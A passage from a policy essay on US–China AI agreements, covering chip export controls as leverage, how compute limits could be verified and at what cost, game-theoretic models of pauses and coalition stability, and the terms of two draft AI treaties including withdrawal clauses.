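Several American writers argue that stricter chip controls would help the United States in a later negotiation. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, recommend extending the American lead over China, partly to gain leverage in international talks. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects stricter controls to improve the American position if the United States ever wants an AI treaty with China.

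The treaty-entry game supports part of this argument. Suppose winning is worth 1.5, the risk of catastrophe is 10%, and chip controls raise the leader's chance of winning from 70% to 80%.

| | Without controls | With controls | Value of an equal agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's expected value from racing | 0.945 | 1.08 | 1 |
| Follower's expected value from racing | 0.405 | 0.27 | 1 |

The controls worsen the follower's alternative to an agreement, so it should concede more. But they also improve the leader's alternative, so the leader now refuses an equal agreement that it would have accepted before. A deal is still possible if the follower compensates the leader by at least 0.08.

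Export controls also make the leader's offer less believable. If Washington presents them as a way to stay ahead, Beijing will assume that Washington will restore them when its lead shrinks. Offering chips in exchange for restraint would also be awkward, since they could help the follower cheat, and the leader might decide that it was safer to keep them at home.

The controls work as a threat only if the follower can avoid them by changing its behavior. The November rule took effect while the two governments were discussing AI safety, and neither government publicly announced anything China could offer in those talks to stop it. A follower that will be penalized whatever it does has no reason to accept a limit, and China can reasonably conclude that it should build its own chips.

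As China makes more of its own chips, American chips lose value as an offer. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Beijing may have been bargaining, or it may have wanted to support domestic manufacturers. If lifting export controls is worth 4 to the follower today and 1 in five years, a leader that waits for more leverage could end up with less to offer.

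Congress could also take the decision to relax the controls away from American negotiators. Wiblin thinks both parties would probably support restoring and strengthening the controls by law. If the president could not relax them without a vote, he would find it easier to refuse China's demands, but he could no longer offer to relax them himself. He could still make that offer if the law let him suspend particular controls while China kept to a verified limit.

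## How verification decides what can be agreed

A president who offers to suspend chip controls while China keeps to a limit needs to know whether China is complying. Verification is how the parties to an agreement check each other's compliance. States will refuse a limit they can't check, and may refuse one if checking it costs too much or reveals too much.

### What an inspector would have to observe

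Each kind of commitment requires different evidence.

| Commitment | What an inspector must establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | That a state reported every serious accident | An unreported accident may leave no trace outside the developer |
| Testing before release | That the model on sale is the one that passed | The inspector needs some access to the model itself |
| Consultation at capability thresholds | What an unreleased system can do | A low score doesn't prove low ability |
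| Limit on training compute | That no training run went over the limit, at declared sites or elsewhere | Chips are visible, but their calculations are not |
| Pause | That nobody is training a more capable model | The same chips go on serving customers |

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking compute because it is physical. Satellites can photograph a large data centre and its power lines, but training data and algorithms are only information, which anyone who has it can copy quickly. An engineer can carry a better training method across a border in their head.

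A state can know where a rival's data centre is without knowing what its chips are computing. Spies and hackers sometimes find out, but Harack and colleagues doubt that they could reliably follow everything in a rival's data centres. A state therefore needs the other side's cooperation to check most rules about training. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. Governments that want to limit the military uses don't want to lose the civilian ones. The same chip can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a new model in the afternoon.

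Better algorithms make inspection harder because they reduce the number of chips needed for a violation. Developers are also learning to train one model across several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors may therefore have to watch even fairly small data centres.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides inspectors' work into checking that declared uses of large amounts of compute follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. At a known data centre, inspectors can do this by accounting for the chips' time. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 6.9 million of those hours, and a forbidden training run would need 2 million, the remaining 300,000 are too few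 for a violation. But ten such sites would have 3 million unexplained hours between them, enough for a forbidden run, so inspectors have to add up the hours for the whole country.

### What is ready and what still needs research

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. They reason that each could eventually verify compliance largely on its own, so a state that got past one would still face the others.

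| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip records traces of what it runs, for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but their security isn't yet good enough, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Could fit existing chips, but engineers still have to design, build and test them |
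| Analogue sensors | Meters record power use, for example, to estimate how much computing took place | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready, but success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple and familiar, but people may lie successfully |
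| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | In use already, but other states can't easily confirm the findings |

The layers that depend on people are closest to being ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress, and they call for investment, pilot programmes and attempts to break the devices. Their working paper had not yet been peer reviewed.

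Scher and Thiergart survey ways the American and Chinese governments could check each other. They think inspectors could start at once by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure the chips stay there. Limiting how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips would also be fairly simple, requiring only minor changes to existing technology. The chips could still answer customers' questions, but they could not efficiently join a training run spread over many sites. Engineers could probably design and test one kind of secure processor for existing chips in less than two years, but the vast majority of the methods in the survey need years of research first.

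Harack and colleagues estimate that a focused effort might produce and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months. New security features inside the chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI compute, because manufacturers have to design and sell a new generation first. Their overall judgements compare what states could verify today with what they could after five years of serious effort.

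| Type of agreement | Today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pooling resources for a joint project | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

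The three reports agree that states could not yet verify a strict limit confidentially, and that they probably could within some years if they tried. The reports are not fully independent, because two researchers each worked on two of them. Their forecasts also assume political will and money that governments have not yet committed.

Scher and Thiergart are hopeful that even a deal needed very soon could be verified, because physical access can often replace missing technology. An inspector who can walk through a data centre and read its records doesn't need a perfect sensor. But such access is the concession a rival government will least want to make.

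### What inspection gives away

States would save a great deal of money by limiting arms, yet they seldom do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that a state could remove this fear by letting its rival inspect, but refuses because the rival would learn more than whether it was cheating. For example, inspectors who confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

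Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. As a hypothetical example, suppose access is measured from 0 to 100. If a rival needs 60 to be sure of compliance and the inspected state can safely allow only 45, they can't agree. A device that gave the rival the same assurance at 40 would make a deal possible. In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states can always reach a deal if inspection reveals nothing of military use, however tempting it is to cheat.

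Their historical cases fit this argument. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured other governments, and the United States invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. These cases show that the problem arises in very different settings, though they can't show how many failed talks would have succeeded without it.

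Frontier AI probably poses a severe trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more intrusive when the restricted activity is quick, easy to move or similar to civilian work, and riskier when other secrets are nearby. Training a forbidden model looks much like training a permitted one. Inspectors would also examine the machines that hold a developer's model weights, methods and customer data, and a rival that stole the weights would gain the capability the agreement was meant to limit.

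The trade-off divides the states whose agreement matters. The United States has the most valuable models that inspections could expose. China has fewer leading models, but its government hides more about its companies, military and stock of advanced chips, so the same inspection rights could reveal more that it wants to conceal. Each can sincerely believe that equal inspection would favour the other. France would worry that information about Mistral might reach larger American competitors. Kenya or Barbados can demand the most open inspections because they have no frontier developer whose secrets could leak. Supplier states fall between these groups, since their shipping records would help inspectors but reveal little about anyone's models.

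These differences affect who could carry out inspections. American inspectors in China, and Chinese inspectors in the United States, would give each government the most confidence in the findings but also the best chance to spy. An international staff would reduce the risk of spying but not remove it, because governments can recruit its members as spies. Inspectors from states without AI developers would have less use for the secrets, but few of those states have enough specialists, and an inspector could still pass information to an ally. Japan and South Korea have the specialists, but China may not regard them as neutral after they joined an American-led supply group.

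Harack and colleagues would leave much of the work to computers that neither side controls alone. The system has four steps.

1. Hardware in the developer's data centre records a digital fingerprint of the code, data and models that the chips use. The fingerprint identifies a file without revealing its contents.
2. The developer sends the files, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that the parties have built and guard together.
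3. Computers there confirm that the files match the fingerprints.
4. They run the agreed checks, which can include secret tests supplied by the other side, and release only the results.

This would reduce the trade-off considerably, but inspectors would still have to examine and monitor the hardware in the developer's own data centre. One version of the system records traffic between chips, and nobody yet knows what it would cost on a large scale. The other uses security features already in some leading chips, but researchers do not yet know whether those features would withstand an attack by a determined government.

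### How much monitoring two rivals would pay for

Coe and Vaynman treat the inspectors' budget as negligible. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, instead counts the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the risk to secrets. Gan models a leader and a follower that both pause capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. Either could attempt a breakout, a secret advance during the pause. The other then has a response window, the time it has to detect and answer the breakout before it becomes decisive.

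| What happens | Payoff to a state, before monitoring costs |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and gets no answer in time | 3.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

Both states prefer a shared pause, which gives each 2.5, to a race, which gives each 1.0. But without monitoring, each does better by advancing whatever the other does. If the other pauses, advancing gives 3.2 instead of 2.5, and if the other advances, it gives 1.0 instead of 0.6. Both states therefore race.

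Monitoring changes this by making a breakout a gamble. If the other state discovers it in time, it restarts its own programme, because racing gives it 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. The cheat then also gets 1.0. Let p be the chance of discovery within the response window. A state keeps the agreement if

2.5 ≥ 1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p)

This holds when p is at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%. In the model, p equals 1 − e^(−mw), where w is the response window in months and m is the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a cheat. To reach 32%, m × w has to be at least 0.383, so

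m ≥ 0.383 ÷ w

With a window of 12 months, m must be at least 0.032 to deter a breakout. At that minimum, monitoring would take about 31 months on average to expose a breakout, so it would usually miss one before the window closes.

Each state's gain from the pause limits how much monitoring it will accept. The pause is worth 2.5 to each state before monitoring, which reduces that value by 27m. A state joins only if the remaining value is at least the 1.0 it would get from racing, so m can be no more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556. Since m must also be at least 0.383 ÷ w, the response window w has to be at least 6.89 months.

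There is plenty of time at the start, because the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Gan assumes that about 81% of the follower's early progress comes from picking up the leader's discoveries, and fewer of these remain as the follower catches up.

The window then shrinks even if both sides comply perfectly. They have stopped capability research but keep installing chips, and their compute doubles every six months. The capability gap stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has more compute to close it. By month 24, its own research would go four times as fast as at the start. Its catch-up time would not fall to a quarter, because learning from the leader does not speed up in the same way.

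| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of the pause after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the two states could still deter a breakout, but the monitoring would leave each with a payoff below the 1.0 it would get from racing. Gan compares this with Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal for a five-year US–China pause.

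The date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and on how similar the two rivals are.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| A state needs one month to restart after a discovery | 14.8 |
| A state needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
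| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never possible |
| The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The rivals are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never possible |

At half the cost, cooperation lasts until the end of the modeled period, because after month 31.8 the pause would end before a cheater could catch up. At double the cost, the states would need a 13.79-month window but have only 12 months on the first day.

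A follower with the leader's compute could catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost would make such an agreement possible at the start, since the window would then need to be only 3.45 months. When states are equally capable, any secret advance puts the cheat ahead at once, so the result depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. The treaty-entry game suggested that evenly matched rivals would be the most willing to agree, and Gan's results imply that they would also need the best verification.

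### How far to trust the dates

The inputs are illustrative. Gan says he has no evidence to guide the values he assigns to survival and strategic control, and he chose the cost of 27 as an example. He does not estimate the preferences of the United States or China. The game has only two players, so it leaves out suppliers that could share shipping records and any third state that could overtake both. The paper dates from November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to test it. Its reasoning about the shrinking window is more useful than its figure of 18.9 months.

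The results also depend on the assumed risk of catastrophe. Gan's game uses lower risks than the AI Futures Project's scenario, though it takes some other numbers from that scenario, such as the follower's 12-month catch-up time. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of causing catastrophe, as in the scenario, a race is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather wait than respond to a breakout, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Cooperation is then possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If the chance is 25%, the states gain so little from a pause that they stop cooperating almost immediately.

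In the model, passing the frozen leader also counts as a decisive win for a follower. But in Gan's calculation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still reach the final level of capability first. A breakout is therefore worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a state could use it for an attack.

Deterrence is also a low standard for a government worried about its survival. At the minimum level of monitoring, an attempted breakout still succeeds 68% of the time. Reducing that to 50% at the start of the pause would lower each state's payoff by about 1.56, slightly more than its whole gain of 1.5. The states in Gan's model accept the remaining danger because each expects the other to calculate correctly and comply. A real government might insist on a margin for error whose burden would exceed the benefits.

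The risk to secrets would shorten the agreement further. Suppose the leader, which has more to hide, counts that risk as a cost of monitoring, so that its total cost rises from 27 to 40 while the follower's stays at 27. The leader will then pay for no more than 0.0375 findings a month, which limits the monitoring available to both states. The required window rises to 10.2 months, and cooperation would end soon after month 6 instead of at month 18.9.

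### What inspection costs do to the three-state deal

The same problem affects the earlier example, in which State A leads, State B follows and State C supplies equipment. B and C could persuade A to accept a capability limit by paying it 3 or by adding a supply guarantee. Neither calculation included the cost of checking that all three states kept the limit. Suppose inspections cost each state 1.5.

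| State (invented) | Limit with payment | After inspection costs | Limit with supply guarantee | After inspection costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −0.5 | +2 | +0.5 |
| B | +2 | +0.5 | +2 | +0.5 |
| C | +2 | +0.5 | +2 | +0.5 |
| Total | +5 | +0.5 | +6 | +1.5 |

State A now rejects the payment deal but still accepts the package. The package remains acceptable to every state because it created more value than the payment deal and divided it evenly, so each state's gain can cover the cost.

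B and C could save the other deal by paying A more. Before inspection costs, any payment between 2 and 7 left all three better off. Now A needs more than 3.5 to cover its loss and its inspections, while B and C together can afford less than 4, so the width of the bargaining range has shrunk from 5 to 0.5. Since each state will exaggerate its costs, they could easily fail to agree on a payment within that range. If inspections cost more than about 1.67 each, their combined cost would exceed the total gain of 5, and no payment would work.

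### Ways to lower the cost

Preparation can make verification less intrusive. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI data centres away from sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware, so that later inspections reveal less. Governments can do this alone, before any talks begin. They can also fund research on network taps and secure processors now, because if they wait for a treaty, only intrusive methods may be available.

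Rivals will trust a device only if they know that the other side hasn't hidden a way around it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each make a security processor to the same specification and install both on every chip. The device would lock if the two processors produced different results, so neither bloc would have to trust the other's processor. Both would still have to trust the sealed enclosure around the mechanism that compares the results, though each bloc might build one layer of the enclosure. Aarne and Petrie think this might raise the cost of the security hardware from about 5% of the chip's cost to 10%. The blocs could also examine a random sample of finished devices. If 1,000 were faulty and inspectors tested one device in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one faulty device.

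The parties can also design an agreement to last longer. If a state needs a month to restart after a discovery, Gan's agreement lasts about four months less, so the parties might keep staff and equipment ready, although a rival could mistake that for preparation to cheat. The window shrinks because compute keeps growing, so limiting new chips during the pause would slow the decline. Supplier states could help enforce this limit with their sales records, but they would lose sales and so ask for more compensation.

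Gan proposes that both states also commit to the same safety research and verify it. This makes the pause safer and more valuable, which justifies more monitoring and weakens the temptation to cheat. In his example, it moves the last date from month 18.9 to month 25.5. However, safety research may be difficult to check. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a study of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety, which found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required close technical work and a lot of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

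### Commitments that need little checking

Some useful commitments need little monitoring. In Gan's game, monitoring has to offset the extra 0.7 that a state gains from an unanswered breakout. If cheating gained a state nothing extra, no monitoring would be needed. Incident notices come close to this case, because a government that hides an accident avoids embarrassment and protects some secrets but doesn't pull ahead in the race. The other side is also better off with some notices than with none, so a notice system can be worthwhile even if nobody can prove that every accident is reported.

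The commitment on human control that Trump and Xi made in Shenzhen is a stronger example, because it concerns military AI, where Harack and colleagues expect verification to remain limited even after five years of work. Each government can keep the promise without monitoring the other, since its own commanders want people in charge of major operations. That would change if automated systems became so much faster that keeping a person involved meant losing.

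States can also choose limits they can check from outside. Most superpower arms agreements during the Cold War covered weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help. In AI, a government can test any model on public sale, and it can download and examine the open-weight models that many Chinese developers release. A rule about released products would therefore need few inspectors, though governments would discover a violation only after the product was in use.

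Politics also affects how much checking states demand. Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network. The book also examines why rivals insist on intrusive verification in some agreements and settle for very little in others.

States could verify a strict cap on the size of data centres with little intrusion, as they could the naval treaties' limits on large warships, because satellites and electricity records would reveal most violations. But the cap would restrain developers less as they learned to train one model across many smaller sites. The parties would then have to let inspectors inside or accept that the cap had lost much of its effect.

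## Who joins first, in which forum, and how a state can leave

Some group of states has to negotiate a limit first, even if inspectors could check it. Those states write most of the rules, and states that join later must accept them or renegotiate them. The order in which states join therefore affects who agrees to a limit and who has a say in it.

### Three possible orders

The United States and China could negotiate alone and then invite other states to join. This would cover the most capable systems fastest, but a two-country agreement wouldn't be enough for long. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that an American pause without China would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, a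 developer in another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began in a similar way. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva. States without nuclear weapons won some changes, including a promise of disarmament talks and a 25-year term instead of an unlimited one, but the basic division between nuclear and non-nuclear states remained. India called the treaty discriminatory and has never joined, although nearly every other country has. Renata Dwan told Goldberg that some developing countries in the Global Digital Compact talks suspected that AI safety would become another such treaty. A text written only by the United States and China would strengthen that suspicion.

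Middle powers could instead write the rules themselves and let the two leaders join later, as the columnist in The Indian Express recommends. Norway took a similar approach to cluster munitions, opening talks outside the UN's usual forum in February 2007, and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin fifteen months later. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and in 2023 the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine. The same outcome would be worse for frontier AI, because the absent states would be building the systems that worry everybody else. The columnist also warns that a regime without China would look like a Western club and encourage a rival bloc with its own standards.

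Negotiations among all UN members would give the most influence to states that mainly use AI, because they are the large majority, but would probably also take the longest. Scholefield and colleagues describe the framework convention as a way to start sooner. States agree on broad aims first and add detailed protocols later. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos favour this approach for AI, but would list the protocols at the outset and set dates for negotiating them. Without such dates, the protocols can be slow to follow. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, but its first protocol with binding emissions cuts came into force only in 2005.

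| Who negotiates first | Who gains influence | What is lost | What could bring in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | The two leaders | Other states' say in the rules | Access to AI and chips, security guarantees, sanctions |
| Middle powers | States with large markets or key suppliers | Control over frontier developers, at least at first | Conditions on market access, and a tested set of rules |
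| All UN members | States that mainly use AI | Speed, and probably strict terms | Aid and access for poorer states; little that would attract the leader |

### Why large coalitions can unravel

Adding states doesn't necessarily make a treaty stronger. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett asked which treaties would survive if no outside power could punish a state for staying out. A treaty is self-enforcing if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

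Suppose 20 identical states could each accept a limit on AI. Each state that accepts it loses 3.5 units of benefit, but its restraint gives every state, including itself, 1 unit of added safety. No state would accept the limit alone, since it would lose 3.5 units to gain 1. If all 20 accept it, each gains 20 units and loses 3.5, for a net gain of 16.5. But a state that leaves would get 19, because it would keep the safety that the other 19 provide without losing the 3.5.

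| Members (invented) | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.5 | 19 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 9 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0, because the other three would then drop the limit |

States keep leaving until only four remain. If one of the four left, the other three would each get 3 − 3.5, or −0.5, so they would abandon the limit and the leaver would get nothing. The treaty is therefore stable with four members, but the 20 states together gain only 66, a fifth of the 330 they would gain if all of them took part. In Barrett's model, a treaty keeps many members only when full cooperation would achieve little more than states would achieve without cooperating.

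Frontier AI differs from this example because the states are far from identical. If either the United States or China left a compute limit, the other would almost certainly stop complying too. Each knows that leaving would end the deal, so an agreement between the two can be stable for the same reason the group of four is. An outsider such as France or the United Arab Emirates could free-ride safely only while it stayed well behind them. If it approached the frontier, it would threaten the limit, which gives the two leaders a reason to pay or pressure it to join.

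A clear common danger can also hold a coalition together. In 2012 Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg had groups play a game in which everyone lost money if the group contributed too little to prevent a disaster. Most groups that knew the exact amount needed contributed it, while groups that knew only a range almost always failed. AI negotiators are like the groups that knew only a range because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how much training compute would produce a particularly dangerous system.

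### How an entry-into-force threshold helps

Most treaties take effect only after a set number of states have ratified them. Until then, a state that ratifies has no treaty duties, so it doesn't risk restraining itself while others carry on. If the treaty in the 20-state example required all 20 to ratify, each state would choose between 16.5 with the treaty and nothing without it, so each would join.

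However, the last state might not believe that the others would enforce the rule. If 19 states had ratified and one refused, the 19 could drop the condition and still get a payoff of 15.5 each. A state that expects this can stay out and get a payoff of 19. An entry-into-force threshold therefore removes the fear of acting alone, but a state will still be tempted to free-ride unless the treaty would be worthless without that state.

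In the earlier example, a coalition allowed developers to sell in its markets only if they tested every frontier model before release. Complying cost the developer 22, and the coalition's markets were worth 30 to it. If the coalition has ten members with markets worth 3 each, eight members can offer 24, so the developer complies, but seven can offer only 21, so it stops selling there. A state that adopted the rule before enough others had would lose access to the models and achieve nothing. If the rule took effect only when members' markets reached 24 in total, no state would face that risk. Two of the ten could still drop out to avoid American tariffs and leave the other eight to enforce the rule.

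The Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, the UK and 40 others, so small states could not bring it into force alone. The obvious equivalent for a frontier AI limit is a clause requiring ratification by the United States and China, though this would let either country delay the agreement for everyone else. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty names 44 states that must ratify it. It opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

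The Kyoto Protocol instead used a share of emissions, and could take effect only after ratification by industrial countries responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 emissions. After the United States refused to ratify in 2001, the protocol could not reach that share without Russia, which ratified in 2004 after the EU had backed its entry to the World Trade Organization. The protocol took effect without the United States, but it never limited American emissions, and Canada announced in 2011 that it would leave. An agreement to limit compute could likewise take effect once countries with a set share of the world's AI chips had joined. If that share were low enough to reach without the United States, the other countries could proceed, but most of the computing they wanted to limit would be outside the agreement.

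### Two draft treaties

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that believes AI far more capable than people at every mental task (artificial superintelligence) is likely to cause human extinction. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also restrict research into better training methods and require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a monitored facility.

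An executive council holds power. Its first members are the United States and China, and it acts by consensus, so each has a veto. The council appoints the head of a technical body that runs inspections, and any council member can overrule that body. Other parties may recommend amendments, which the council is free to reject, but amendments the council agrees on bind all parties. A review conference open to all parties meets every three years.

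The draft would build up to this in stages.

1. The two governments declare principles of responsible AI use and promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI.
2. They exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and notify each other of very large training runs. Other states may start voluntary reports in the same format.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to check how chips are used.
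4. The full agreement takes effect and expands to other countries.
5. The parties work on making superintelligence safe, and lift the restrictions only if they succeed.

The incident channel that the two governments agreed in September 2026 resembles part of stage two, but they have not announced the reports or the notices of training runs. Scher and colleagues present the sequence as one possible path and give no dates.

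Scholefield and colleagues' conditional AI safety treaty, which includes the audits and possible pause described earlier, is less strict. Government AI safety institutes would set and revise the compute threshold at which the treaty's duties begin, and the audits would examine a developer's security and management as well as its models. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models, and would apply to every developer, including a joint international laboratory.

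| | Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft | Conditional AI safety treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Essential parties | United States and China at first, then as many states as possible | Must include the United States and China |
| Main limit | Ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Audits above a threshold, with a pause if the risk is too high |
| Who can stop a training run | American or Chinese inspectors, or the technical body | National governments, on the institutes' judgement |
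| Who changes the threshold | The technical body, subject to each council member's veto | The institutes |
| Length | Unlimited | Not specified |
| Leaving | Twelve months' notice and surrender of large groups of chips | Not specified |

The most serious objection to the council is that other countries would have to obey rules they did not shape. Under the draft, a French company would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at its data centre to train a model with more than 10²² FLOP, about a thirtieth of the compute used to train GPT-3. France would have no vote on the threshold or on the inspectors' instructions. Scher and colleagues cite the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, but that board has 35 members.

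They reply that fewer decision-makers can change the rules faster. This is a reasonable argument for compute thresholds, which need frequent updates because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third each year. It is much weaker for amendments that change the treaty's purpose or create new duties, because these amendments would be less frequent and could wait for a wider vote. The council can also admit more members, but the two founders would decide which ones.

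The conditional treaty would spread influence more widely, because several middle powers have safety institutes. Scholefield and colleagues list institutes in Japan, Canada, France, Singapore, the UK, the US and the EU, and five Chinese organisations that together do similar work. Most states have no institute, so they would still depend on others' judgement, though regional institutes could help them. The proposal leaves open what happens if the American and Chinese institutes disagree about a model, which they probably would.

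### The right to leave

A government is more likely to join if it can leave when circumstances change. Suppose a state sees an 80% chance that a limit works well, which it values at +2, and a 20% chance that an outsider overtakes it, which it values at −10 if it must keep to the limit but only −1 if it can leave. Joining is then worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4 if the state can't leave, so it refuses, but 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = +1.4 if it can. Its partners can leave too, which makes the limit less dependable, but even if that reduces the +2 to +1.5, joining is still worth +1.

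In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026), Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, recommends a compute limit that lasts five years. During that time the parties would create an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more or let it end.

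The proposal reverses the order of the ozone treaties. In 1985 states agreed to study the ozone problem and left binding cuts for later. Finke would start with binding limits and set the conditions for lifting them later, because AI develops too fast for states to wait. The organisation could also observe how safety research progressed under the limits before deciding what to require.

One weakness of a fixed term, as Finke points out, is that developers who expect the agreement to end can prepare to expand as soon as it does. The deadline also favors the state that most wants to resume unrestricted development, since it only has to refuse both the conditions and the extension. The unlimited term in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft favors the state that most wants to keep the limit, because it can veto any relaxation. A leading state would probably prefer Finke's version,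 and a follower may prefer the unlimited term.

Finke would also let a state withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He bases this on a case in which a state outside the agreement gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a party that gave notice when construction began could resume unrestricted training as the rival site opened. With twelve months' notice, it would have to wait another eight months, which is longer than American models' lead over Chinese ones, seven months according to Finke's paper.

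Four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements studied by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau, so most of them required longer notice.

| Agreement or proposal | Notice required |
|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1 year |
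| Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft | 1 year, and surrender of chips |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years |

The four-month period works only if a party detects the construction at once. If its intelligence agencies take two months to discover the site, the rival gets a two-month head start. Finke acknowledges that faster building would also give the rival a head start. Short notice also gives the remaining parties little time to respond if a large developer leaves. Finke would include the withdrawal clause only because some capable state may stay outside the agreement. If every capable state joined, he would not recommend a right to withdraw.

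The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft makes leaving much harder. During the twelve months, a departing state must hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. Afterwards, other states could still use sabotage or military force to stop it from building superintelligence. These terms follow from the belief that a single such system could kill everyone. But a government that is less certain of the danger may refuse to join, especially if two other governments can change the rules after it has signed. It would also be hard to make the United States or China surrender its chips.

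### What consensus did in the weapons and cyber talks

The autonomous weapons talks show how well a forum works when any state can block a decision. They take place under a convention with 128 parties. States began with informal expert meetings in 2014 and set up a formal group in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the group, told Reuters in March 2026 that if states waited, "we will be overtaken by technological developments", as ThePrint reported.

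In September the group agreed on a text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). A United Nations (2026) transcript describes it as elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so the text left open whether the rules would be binding. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026) reports that American and Russian delegates had spent about fifteen hours editing the draft and had removed a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike.

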